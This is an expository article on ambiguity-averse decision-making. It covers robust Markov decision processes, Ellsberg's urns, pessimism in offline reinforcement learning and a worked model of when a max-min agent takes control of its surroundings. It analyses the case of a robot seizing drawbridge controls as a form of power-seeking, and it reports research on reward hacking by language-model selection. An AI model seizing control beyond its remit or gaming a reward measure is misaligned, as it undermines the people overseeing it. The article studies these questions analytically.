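# When uncertainty-averse agents act to control their environment rather than stay put

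## The question: staying put, learning, standardising or taking control

An ambiguity-averse (or uncertainty-averse) agent ranks an option lower because its probabilities are unknown. Economists use the idea to describe people who avoid bets with unknown odds, operations researchers use it to plan with little data, and AI researchers use it to design systems that act carefully where they know little. In one common formal version, the agent judges every plan by its worst plausible result. If the agent has only old records to go on, it tends to keep to what it knows. An agent that can act on its surroundings has other ways to escape unknown odds, some of them bold.

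A delivery robot crosses a town many times a day. Its usual route takes 30 minutes. The canal road takes 20, plus a 30-minute wait if the drawbridge is up. The robot knows only that the chance of the bridge being up is somewhere between 10% and 50%, so the average trip by the canal road takes between 23 and 35 minutes. A robot that plans for the middle of that range, 29 minutes, takes the canal road, while an ambiguity-averse robot that plans for 35 minutes keeps to its usual route.

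The robot then has four options. It can stay put and keep driving the 30-minute route. It can gather information by watching the bridge for a month. It can standardise, for example by getting the harbour master to raise the bridge only at fixed hours, so that any trip between those hours takes 20 minutes. Or it can take control, so that the bridge responds to the robot's signal. Standardising and taking control may both give a 20-minute trip, but only taking control lets the robot, rather than the harbour master, decide when boats can pass.

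### Planning when the probabilities are unknown

The standard model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from a few parts. There are states (where the robot is, whether the bridge is up) and actions (turn left, wait). For each state and action, transition probabilities give the chance of every possible next state, and a reward scores the step. Those chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there, which is what "Markov" means. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in its most general form it may use everything the agent has seen so far. The value of a policy $\pi$, when the transition probabilities are $P$, is the expected sum of its rewards:

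$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\,\big]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less. An agent that knows $P$ only has to find the policy with the highest value.

Usually somebody has estimated $P$ from records, and records are finite. A policy that does very well under the estimate may do badly under a slightly different $P$. A robust MDP therefore replaces the single $P$ with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which holds all the transition probabilities that remain plausible given the data. One simple recipe in Grand-Clément's notes starts from the observed frequencies and admits every $P$ within a margin $\epsilon$ of them, adjusting the margin to the number of observations behind each transition. The agent then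 solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P)$$

Under the max-min objective, the agent finds, for each policy, the model in the set under which that policy earns least. What the policy earns there is its worst-case value, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst-case value is highest. Researchers often describe this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, called "nature", picks the probabilities that hurt that policy most. The adversary is a way to interpret the formula and doesn't require anyone to believe that the environment is hostile.

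It usually comes with two simplifications. First, most work assumes rectangularity, roughly that nature can choose the worst probabilities separately for each state, because the computation is otherwise very hard. Second, the set $\mathcal{P}$ stays the same whatever the agent does, so we need a different model for an agent whose actions can shrink it.

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, call the decision-maker behind this formula "risk neutral but ambiguity averse". The expectation averages over random outcomes without penalising variability, and only the minimum accounts for not knowing $P$. They list applications from medical decisions and hospital operations to energy systems and the interdiction of nuclear weapons projects.

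Someone also has to decide how large the set should be. Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, study a manager who must decide when to replace buses and has only past mileage to forecast future use. Their set contains every mileage distribution that the data do not reject at a chosen level of confidence. A larger set protects the manager against worse distributions but leads to poorer results under the others. They first show this trade-off with a simpler problem, estimating the share of black balls in an urn after 50 draws. Moving the plain estimate a tenth of the way towards one half gives better results when the true share is 40%, but worse results when it is 10%.

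### Risk and ambiguity

The distinction between luck and ignorance is older than robust MDPs. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated "risk", which numerical probabilities can represent, from uncertainty that they cannot. Many of his colleagues doubted that the distinction affected what people do. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) proposed choices in which it would.

Ellsberg asked people which of two urns they would rather bet on, each holding 100 balls that were either red or black. The known urn held 50 of each colour, while the proportion in the other was undisclosed. A correct bet on the colour of one drawn ball would pay $100. Most people preferred the known urn when red was the winning colour, and preferred it again when black was. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because together they imply that red and black each have a chance below one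 half in the unknown urn, yet the two chances must add up to one. Betting on the known urn involves risk, where the outcome is uncertain but its probability is known, whereas betting on the unknown urn involves ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probability itself.

Some people preferred the unknown urn both times, so ambiguity aversion is common but not universal. The aversion was also not extreme. Ellsberg described people as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates implied, without actually expecting the worst.

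The max-min rule came a generation later. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, suggest that a person facing the unknown urn has too little information to settle on one probability distribution, keeps a whole set $C$ of them in play, and values a bet $f$ by its lowest expected utility:

$$J(f)=\min_{P\in C}\int u(f)\,dP$$

Here $u$ is the utility of an outcome. If utility is measured in dollars, a bet on the known urn is worth 50. If the set allows any share of red in the unknown urn from 30% to 70%, a bet on red is worth 30, as if the urn held 30 red balls, and a bet on black is also worth 30, as if it held 70 red balls. The rule avoids the contradiction by evaluating each bet under its own least favourable distribution.

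Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if by this rule. Under one axiom, which they call uncertainty aversion, a hedge that mixes two equally good bets is at least as good as either. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose a colour in the unknown urn has an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds, so the toss raises the bet's value from 30 to 50. They also note that their axioms lead to the minimax criterion, which the statistician Abraham Wald had recommended for problems without a usable prior. A robust MDP applies the same reasoning to a whole course of action rather than a single bet.

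Some decision criteria are less extreme than planning for the worst case. In the smooth ambiguity model, the agent works out its expected utility under each model of the world, applies a function that gives more weight to low values, and averages the results. With multiplier preferences, the agent considers any distribution but gives less weight to those further from a reference model. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2019) applies a related criterion to an MDP, with a single parameter that ranges from ordinary Bayesian averaging to the full worst case.

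### What data can remove and what they cannot

Watching the bridge for a month narrows the plausible range for how often it is up, but doesn't reduce the variation from one trip to the next. An operator who knows that the bridge is up exactly 20% of the time still cannot tell whether it will be up when the robot arrives.

*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between ambiguity and risk with two boxes of marbles. One box always pays zero. The other holds marbles whose payoffs the player does not know, so an ambiguity-averse player avoids it. If the player then learns the payoffs and they average zero, the ambiguity is gone, but the draw is still a gamble. A player averse only to ambiguity is now indifferent between the boxes, while a risk-averse player still takes the certain zero. With unlimited data, the models in a max-min agent's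 set all come to agree, so taking the minimum over them makes no difference and the agent maximises expected reward.

This is a problem for any simple account in which ambiguity aversion drives an agent to regularise the world. Once the odds of the bridge are known, a robot that is averse only to ambiguity does not mind the variation itself. It has a reason to want the timetable if it shortens the average trip. The robot would want the timetable for the sake of regularity only if it were also averse to risk.

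Data can also fail to help because the odds may change. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024), a paper on robust planning with incomplete observations, separates static uncertainty, where nature fixes all the probabilities once, from dynamic uncertainty, where nature may choose them afresh each time the agent visits a state. Under static uncertainty, the robot can gradually learn the bridge's odds from records. Under dynamic uncertainty, last month's records put no limit on what nature picks next, so scouting cannot reduce the ambiguity, which the ambiguity-averse robot does mind. Either somebody has to make the bridge follow a rule, or the robot has to operate the bridge itself. Learning therefore differs from standardising and control because it changes what the agent knows about fixed odds, whereas a timetable or a switch changes the odds.

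An example in Grand-Clément's notes quantifies this. From a starting state, the agent picks one of two actions. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1, the other to a bad state with no reward, and either way the agent then returns to the start. It does not know which action is the good one, and the uncertainty set contains both possibilities. An agent that must use the same rule at every visit can do no better than toss a coin each time, which guarantees a value of about 2.37 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. An agent with memory can toss the coin once, then keep repeating the action if it led to the good state or switch permanently if it didn't, which guarantees 4.29. The agent learns even though the max-min objective contains no bonus for curiosity.

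If nature instead reassigns the two actions at every visit, what the agent saw last time doesn't help it, and the best guarantee falls back to 2.37. The agent would recover the 4.29 if it could stop the reassignment, and would get 4.74, the most the problem allows, if it could choose the assignment itself.

In that example, learning carries no penalty and the agent has no safe option, whereas the robot can fall back on the 30-minute route. The max-min robot judges the plan "watch the bridge, then choose" by its worst case, in which the bridge turns out to be up half the time and the robot returns to the 30-minute route, having gained nothing from watching. If watching carries any penalty, the robot stays put. The same rule therefore leads to learning in one case and staying put in the other. Other designs have staying put built in. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe an agent that switches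 to a default policy, such as stopping, once its set of candidate models grows too large, whatever those models predict.

### Fixed data and live surroundings

Much of the research on cautious agents concerns the offline setting, in which the agent must choose a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. If the robot has only last year's logs, it cannot scout or change the logs, but it can give a lower score to plans that they barely cover, which makes it favour the route it knows. In the interactive setting, the agent's actions produce its later data or change its surroundings. The other three responses then become possible, provided the agent has actions that bring them about. For example, a robot that cannot contact the harbour master cannot ask for a timetable.

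The question is whether ambiguity aversion itself favours one of the four responses or whether the circumstances decide. Those circumstances are what the agent can learn from data, whether a safe option exists, what each response requires and what the agent has the power to do. Seeing an ambiguity-averse agent take control of its surroundings doesn't answer the question, because an agent without that aversion could have reason to do the same. The robot that went by the middle of the range had no aversion to ambiguity, and it too would gain from the bridge switch, which cuts its average trip from 29 minutes to 20. To attribute the response to the aversion, one has to compare two agents that face the same circumstances and differ only in how they treat unknown odds.

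## Why a pessimistic agent with a fixed dataset stays near what the data cover

Suppose a clinic wants a program to choose a treatment from old records alone. Of the 400 patients who had the standard treatment, 240 recovered, or 60%. Ten experimental treatments had four patients each. Each of the ten cures only half the people who take it, but the program can't determine this from the records. There is about a 98% chance that at least one of the ten shows three or four recoveries out of four, which is a better record than the standard treatment's 60%. If the program picks the treatment with the best record, it will therefore almost certainly pick one that is worse than the standard.

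Each of these averages is unbiased, but the highest is usually an overestimate, because small samples can stray far from the truth and choosing the highest favours those that strayed upwards. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation, in which an action can have the highest average only because the dataset contains so few tries of it.

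If the program kept treating patients, the average would probably drop towards 50% after another 20, and the program would switch back. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, accordingly describes overestimates as benign for exploration when the learner can collect new data. In the offline setting, there are no new data to correct them. Overestimates also spread in longer tasks, because the estimated value of an action includes the estimated value of the states it leads to. One lucky record can therefore inflate the estimates for a whole series of earlier decisions.

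### The lower-confidence-bound rule

The standard repair is to score each action by a cautious estimate. The learner counts how many times the action $a$ appears in the data, $n(a)$, and computes its average payoff, $\hat\mu(a)$. It then subtracts a penalty and picks the action with the highest result:

$$\text{score}(a)=\hat\mu(a)-\frac{c}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

The square root is there because the typical error of an average shrinks at that rate: four times as many observations halve it. The constant $c$ sets how much confidence the designer wants. With $c=1$, the standard treatment beats an experimental one that has a better average:

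| Treatment | Patients | Recovered | Average | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Experimental | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Even if all four patients had recovered, the experimental treatment would score only 0.50. With 21 recoveries among 28 patients, it would score 0.56 and the agent would choose it. The treatment scores low because it has few records, not because any evidence shows it is bad.

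This is a simple form of the max-min objective. If the uncertainty set contains every recovery rate within $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the observed average, each score in the table is a worst-case value.

A short argument shows what the rule guarantees. Write $\Gamma(a)$ for the penalty, and suppose that every average lies within its penalty of the true value $\mu(a)$. Let $a^*$ be the action that is really best and $\hat a$ the one that the learner picks. Then

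$$\mu(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\ \ge\ \hat\mu(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\ \ge\ \mu(a^*)-2\Gamma(a^*)$$

The first step holds because the score is a lower bound on the truth, the second because $\hat a$ had the highest score, and the third because the average for $a^*$ is off by at most $\Gamma(a^*)$. The learner therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action. This bound doesn't depend on the penalties for the other actions, so it doesn't matter how many of the other treatments have few records. But the guarantee is weak if the best treatment has few records. If only four patients received it, the bound allows a loss of up to 1 and so guarantees nothing.

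Jin, Yang and Wang extended this argument to sequences of decisions. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts from the last step of the task and works backwards. At step $h$ it scores action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\text{score}_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s')-\Gamma_h(s,a)$$

The first term is the estimated reward, and the sum is the estimated average value of the possible next states $s'$. The penalty $\Gamma_h$ is large enough to cover the likely error in both estimates. The algorithm keeps the result within the range of possible values, picks the best action in each state, and repeats the calculation for the previous time step.

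Jin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most twice the total penalty expected under the optimal policy. They then studied linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. If the data cover the optimal policy well, the shortfall in these MDPs shrinks as one over the square root of the number of recorded trajectories. In the worst case, no offline algorithm can improve on the method by more than factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task.

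The agent penalizes unfamiliar actions by subtracting the bonus that exploration algorithms would add. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out a drawback of this penalty, which is that the policy avoids regions the data cover poorly even when their true value is high.

Plain imitation sometimes does better than pessimism. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, showed that if the best action makes up more than half of the records, a learner that picks the most frequent action has an error that falls exponentially with the size of the dataset. Their guarantee for the pessimistic lower-confidence-bound rule improves only with the square root of that size. But relying on imitation requires knowing that the people behind the records were competent. In sequential problems, they found that the pessimistic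 rule came close to the best possible performance for most mixtures of expert and poor data, without being told the mixture.

### Penalising an unreliable model

The practical algorithms came slightly before this theory. Counting doesn't work for a walking robot because its joint angles never repeat exactly. In 2020, two groups instead had their agents learn a model of the dynamics and measured where that model was unreliable.

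*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) sorts every combination of state and action into known and unknown. In the paper's implementation, four neural networks each predict the next state, and a combination counts as unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. The agent then plans in an altered copy of the learned world, in which every unknown combination leads to a state called HALT. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a bad reward there at every step. The paper proves that a policy's value in this altered world is approximately a lower bound on its value in the real one. It also proves that any offline algorithm can do badly when the data miss places that the optimal policy visits.

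In tests on four simulated robots with five datasets each, MOReL had the best result in 12 of the 20 cases, while the next best algorithm led in five. A planner without the HALT state learned well at first, but on three of the robots its performance could collapse after a few hundred updates as it exploited errors in the model. Data quality strongly affected the results. On a one-legged hopping robot, MOReL scored 3,642 with data from a partly trained policy and 2,354 with data from random movements.

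Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the hard boundary with a gradual one. The agent plans with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u$ estimates the model's error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An agent can therefore pass briefly through uncertain territory if enough reward lies beyond it. If $u$ is never smaller than the true error, the learned policy does at least as well as any alternative, less twice $\lambda$ times the model error that the alternative would accumulate. In practice nobody can check that condition, and MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any of its models predicts. That figure includes ordinary noise as well as ignorance, so the implemented agent avoids some risk along with ambiguity.

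MOPO also shows that an agent can stay near the data without copying them. The researchers took a dataset of a simulated cheetah learning to run and rewarded jumping instead. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO's policy scored 4,017 by reaching states absent from the data, while the best method without a learned model scored 1,070. The penalty allowed this because it depends on the model's estimated error, which can stay small some way beyond the recorded states.

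Both constructions are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to physical robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined trajectories in an absorbing state, as MOReL does, and gives that state a reward of zero.

### When the world may differ from the records

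Besides being scarce, the data may not match the environment the agent will act in, because the world has changed since they were recorded or because they come from a simulator that differs from the real robot. In *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed guarding against both problems at the same time, a principle they named double pessimism.

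The delivery robot shows how the two combine. Suppose its logs show the bridge up on 20% of trips, which gives the canal road an average of 26 minutes, compared with 30 for the usual route. If the harbour master may now be raising the bridge on as many as 30% of trips, the worst-case average is 29 minutes. The robot then adds a penalty for scarce data. With a short log the penalty might be three minutes, which keeps the robot on its usual route, while with a long log it might be half a minute, and the robot takes the canal road. But if the bridge may now be up on as many as 35% of trips, the worst-case average is 30.5 minutes before any penalty, so the robot keeps to its usual route however long the log is.

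Zhang, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Robustness*, put both penalties into one update rule, which the learner applies to each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\,\big(r+\gamma V(s')-\gamma\,\kappa_{s,a}(V)-b_n\big)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how far each record moves the estimate. The term $b_n$ is the penalty for scarce data and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The penalty for a mismatch, $\kappa$, grows with how far the probabilities may have shifted and with the differences in value between the possible next states. More records don't reduce $\kappa$, so an agent can keep it low only by favouring actions after which a shift in the probabilities would matter little, such as taking a route without a drawbridge.

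Using both layers also requires data with wider coverage. The proof by Blanchet and colleagues requires records of the places that the best robust policy would visit in the altered environments as well as the original. *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Xu, 2024) has a similar condition. Its algorithm first computes the worst-case value over the possible environments and then subtracts a penalty for scarce data. Its bound on the shortfall is based on the environment in which the best robust policy visits the places with the least data.

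### Marking down unfamiliar answers from a language model

The clinic's mistake also occurs when a program chooses among answers from a language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N answers to a question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. More answers should help, but they also raise the chance that an odd one scores high by accident. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a flawed measure without doing the task well.

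Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from the reward model's score for each answer. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of them. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, and the penalty is a multiple of its error. Exploring agents often receive a bonus, known as a curiosity reward, for the same kind of error, so they call their method "caution".

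They tested it with a language model of three billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| How the program chooses | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best result at any N | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, 512 answers | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
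| Reward model minus penalty, 512 answers | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, 512 answers | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the damage from extra candidates on GSM8K, the only benchmark whose questions the researchers had used to train the small network. On the other two benchmarks, the program did best when it returned the most typical answer without using the reward model. The penalty measures how typical an answer is, not whether it is right, but it helped because the reward model made its worst mistakes on atypical answers.

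### The case for less pessimism

*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) still calls pessimism a prominent approach to offline learning, but researchers disagree about how much of it an agent needs. The basic penalty assumes that outcomes vary as widely as they could, which *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes as overly pessimistic. A penalty based on the variance in the recorded outcomes is smaller wherever those outcomes are fairly steady, and it still gives a guarantee.

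Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, go further and drop the penalty. They first compare agents that differ only in how they treat unknown odds. Each agent gets 100 pulls on a two-armed slot machine and a dataset of pulls from the first arm only, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty always pulls the first arm. An agent with no penalty averages over the plausible payoffs of the second arm, tries it briefly, and then settles on whichever arm seems better, so it loses slightly when the second arm is worse but gains a lot when it is better.

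This is strong evidence that the aversion causes the agent to stay put, but the neutral agent gains only because it can keep learning after deployment. The penalised agent could also learn then, but it doesn't because the researchers compute its penalty from the original dataset, so pulling the second arm would not reduce the penalty.

The same approach had mixed results on larger problems. The paper's algorithm, Neubay, set new records on seven of 33 datasets, mostly of simulated robots, and three of those gains were statistically significant. Its average score was lower than the best pessimistic method's in all four groups of tasks. The gap was small in one group (80.1 against 83.6) and large in another, where a simulated ant must find its way through a maze (28.8 against 64.9). Neubay was among the best methods on 10 of the 18 datasets with poor or fairly broad data, but on only three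 of the 15 with narrow data.

Ni and colleagues also added penalties of different sizes to Neubay and changed nothing else. On the main group of walking and hopping tasks, a small penalty made no difference to the average score, while the largest cut it from 80.1 to 57.4. But on one hopping dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Even without a penalty, Neubay limits how far it goes into unfamiliar territory by cutting off an imagined trajectory when the model becomes more uncertain than it ever was on the data. These results favour adjusting pessimism to the dataset over removing it.

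Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that mild pessimism is not always better. They trained a network to control a simulated two-jointed arm with its shoulder in four positions, a quarter-turn apart, and tested it in other positions around the circle. When the penalties followed the same pattern in all four positions, the arm performed almost perfectly even with penalties ten times the highest possible reward. When the penalties differed between positions in a way that broke the task's symmetry, performance fell as the penalties grew. They also proved, for an idealised network, that a mild but lopsided penalty can lead to worse performance than a very large symmetric one. Real datasets often cover some positions better than others, so penalties based on coverage tend to be lopsided.

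Heavy caution in offline training can also cause problems later. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model offline at three levels of conservatism, then let it continue learning online from an imperfect reward model. The more conservative the offline training, the more reward hacking followed. With only three levels, though, chance would produce that order one time in six.

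### Why avoidance is the only response left

An action is "familiar" here if the data cover it, even if it is neither modest nor safe. Suppose last year's logs came from a robot that took over and used the bridge controls on every trip. Taking over the bridge would then carry almost no penalty, while leaving it to the harbour master would be the unfamiliar option. A pessimistic learner with those logs would keep operating the bridge. The penalty does not protect against a powerful or harmful action that appears often in the records and earned a high reward there.

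The penalty for each state and action depends on the dataset, which is complete before the agent compares any plans. The agent's choice of plan therefore determines which penalties it incurs but cannot change their size. In the clinic, 24 more patients with the same rate of recovery would cut the penalty on the experimental treatment from 0.50 to 0.19 and make it the top choice. A learner that collects its own data could treat those patients, and one with a mentor could ask about them. The program with only old records cannot add patients, so it can lower its total penalty only by avoiding actions that the records barely cover.

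## A worked model: what changes when actions alter the uncertainty

In the interactive setting, an agent may have better options than avoiding whatever its records barely cover. To compare them with staying put, we can give each action $a$ its own uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}(a)$ and its own cost $c(a)$. The max-min objective becomes

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}(a)}\ \big[\,V(a,P)-c(a)\,\big]$$

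Here $V(a,P)$ is the expected payoff if the agent takes action $a$, then makes the best choices still open to it, and model $P$ is true. An action can improve the worst case in two ways. It can remove bad models from the set, as a timetable for the drawbridge does. It can also raise the payoff under a bad model, as scouting can by letting the robot turn back to its usual route. Scouting doesn't change the set, because nobody knows in advance what the scout will find.

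### Planning with an adjustable uncertainty set

Researchers in optimisation call $\mathcal{U}(a)$ a decision-dependent uncertainty set. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) illustrates it with a driver who must cross a small road network. Any road may be up to 50% longer than the map shows, but the percentage increases for all the roads add up to at most 50. In one version, the driver may also secure a single road, at no cost, so that it is at most 10% longer than the map shows.

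| Planner | Length on the map | Worst-case length |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the uncertainty | 95 | 127 |
| Plans for the worst case | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| Plans for the worst case and may secure one road | 95.3 | 108.1 |

The shortest route on the map includes one road of 64 units, which could grow to 96. A driver who plans for the worst case avoids that road and takes five shorter ones. But if the driver can secure a road, the best plan is to secure the 64-unit road and use it. The same objective leads to avoidance when the uncertainty is fixed and to intervention when the driver can change it.

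Nohadani and Sharma call this "proactive uncertainty control", and they suggest that the same kind of set could describe paying for a more accurate measurement. But while securing a road rules out the longest lengths, surveying it may reveal that the road is long. A formula that lowers the maximum length whenever the driver pays for a survey is therefore right only if the survey rules out those lengths.

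Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, distinguish decisions that change the time at which the planner learns an uncertain quantity from decisions that change the probabilities themselves. Gathering information belongs to the first kind, and standardising and acquiring control belong to the second.

Their experiments concern decisions that change probabilities, such as a shop's prices, which affect demand. They compared two planners that both prepare for the worst probability distribution in a set, but only one planner's set changes with its decisions. Allowing for the planner's influence cut the gap between predicted and actual results by up to 65% on average in the pricing problem. In a problem about where to build facilities, it cut actual costs by up to 7% on average. On the larger pricing problems, the computation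 took between 2 and 25 times as long. Since both planners were ambiguity-averse, these figures measure the benefit of a more accurate model, not whether the aversion itself favours intervention.

Zhao, Raut and colleagues (2026), in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Enhancing Power System Resilience during Wildfires*, apply the idea to a robust MDP. A grid operator decides hour by hour which power lines to switch off in dangerous weather. If a line is in the fire zone but the fire has not reached it, the chance that it still works in the next period is

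$$g-b\,|f|$$

where $g$ is its reliability when it carries no power, $f$ is the power flowing through it, and $b$ measures how much that flow adds to the risk. The operator has several candidate models of these chances and plans for the worst of them. Because the flow appears in every candidate, rerouting power changes the whole set.

On test networks with 54 and 138 nodes, the resulting policy switched off heavily loaded lines when the fire risk was high and restored them soon after it fell. It cost substantially less than a plan that optimised each hour separately and ignored the uncertainty. But the two plans also differed in whether they accounted for later hours, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity aversion.

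### Five options for one agent

An invented example can isolate that effect. An agent can stay with a familiar activity that pays 5, or venture into an unfamiliar one that pays somewhere between 0 and 12. These payoffs are averages that already allow for ordinary luck, so what the agent doesn't know is the average itself. It has three other options:

- **Probing** costs 1 and reveals what the venture pays before the agent chooses between venturing and staying.
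- **Standardising** costs 1 and narrows the venture's payoff to between 6.5 and 7.5.
- **Control** costs 2 and fixes the payoff at 8.

The table compares a max-min agent with an agent that maximises expected value and considers every payoff in a range equally likely.

| Option | Payoff after cost | Worst-case value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Venture | 0 to 12 | 0 | 6 |
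| Probe | 4 to 11 | 4 | 6.04 |
| Standardise | 5.5 to 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Control | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The figures for probing take one more step. If the venture pays less than 5, the agent stays and gets 5, and otherwise it ventures. Its worst result is therefore 5 minus the cost of the probe. On average it gets

$$\frac{5}{12}\times 5+\frac{7}{12}\times 8.5-1\approx 6.04$$

because the venture pays more than 5 in seven cases out of twelve, and then pays 8.5 on average.

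The max-min agent takes control, while the expected-value agent probes. They face the same options and differ only in how they treat what they don't know, so ambiguity aversion causes the agent to take control here. The expected-value agent values venturing, standardising and control at 6 each. The max-min agent values them at 0, 5.5 and 6 respectively, and the less an option leaves unknown, the higher it ranks.

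The max-min agent takes control if it costs less than 2.50, because standardising is then the worse option. The expected-value agent takes control if it costs less than 1.96. Uncertainty aversion therefore changes the choice only when control costs between 1.96 and 2.50.

The limit of one option per agent also matters. If the agent could probe first and then use any of the others, the expected-value agent would get 6.50 on average. It would standardise or take control whenever it found that the venture paid less than 6, which happens half the time. The max-min agent would still take control at once, because probing first would lower its worst case from 6 to 5.

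### When control is untried

So far the agent has known exactly what control would yield. Suppose instead that it has never operated the controls, and that control may yield anything from 2 to 8 before its cost. The worst-case value of control then falls from 6 to 0, so the max-min agent standardises, which guarantees 5.5. If standardising is also untried, and might yield as little as 2 before its cost, its worst-case value is 1 and the agent stays put.

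The agent's attitude to uncertainty is the same in all these cases. An agent that is averse to unknown odds is also averse to them in its own interventions. Control beats standardising only if the agent can rule out every payoff below 7.5, so even a small doubt about that is enough to remove control's advantage. An agent with records of thousands of hours at the controls may be able to rule out those payoffs, but one that has only read about the controls probably can't.

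This limits any general claim that ambiguity aversion leads to power-seeking. Ambiguity aversion leads an agent to prefer control to an uncertain venture only when the agent is more certain about what control will bring. Research on prevention and robust policy deals with cases where the intervention's effects are fairly well understood and the hazard is not.

### Why information can be worth nothing to a max-min agent

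The max-min agent valued probing at 4, one less than staying put, so it gave the information no value and only subtracted the payoff lost by probing. This result isn't specific to the numbers chosen here.

Suppose an agent makes a single choice and may randomise, for example by tossing a coin between two actions. Let $x$ be the probabilities it gives to its actions, and let $R(x,P)$ be its expected payoff under model $P$. If it must choose without further information, the best guarantee it can get is the maximum over $x$ of the minimum over $P$. If somebody will tell it the true model first, it can choose the best $x$ for that model, and its guarantee is the minimum over $P$ of the maximum over $x$. The most it would pay to be told is the difference between the two sides of

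$$\max_{x}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} R(x,P)\ \le\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ \max_{x} R(x,P)$$

The left side can't be larger than the right, because for any choice $x_0$ and model $P_0$, the worst payoff of $x_0$ is at most $R(x_0,P_0)$, which is at most the best payoff available under $P_0$. Free information therefore never lowers the guarantee.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that the two sides are equal under three conditions. The agent can randomise over a finite list of actions. Payoffs are linear, so a half-and-half mixture of two models gives the average of their payoffs. The uncertainty set is closed, bounded and convex, where convex means that it contains every mixture of its models. Under these conditions, the set contains a least favourable model, under which even an agent that knows the truth can earn no more than the uninformed guarantee. The max-min agent judges an offer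 of information by the case in which it learns that this model is true. The information is worth nothing in that case, so the agent declines it at any positive price.

In the five-option example, the worst news is that the venture pays 5 or less. The agent then stays and gets 5, which it could have had without asking.

The exception comes from sets with gaps. Suppose action A pays $t$ and action B pays $10-t$. If $t$ is either 0 or 10, one action pays 10 and the other nothing. Tossing a coin guarantees an expected payoff of 5, while knowing $t$ guarantees 10, so a max-min agent would pay up to 5 to find out. If $t$ may be anything from 0 to 10, it might be exactly 5, and knowing that would not help. The table adds a case in between:

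| Possible values of $t$ | Guarantee without knowing | Guarantee with knowing | Most the agent would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 to 3, or 7 to 10 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
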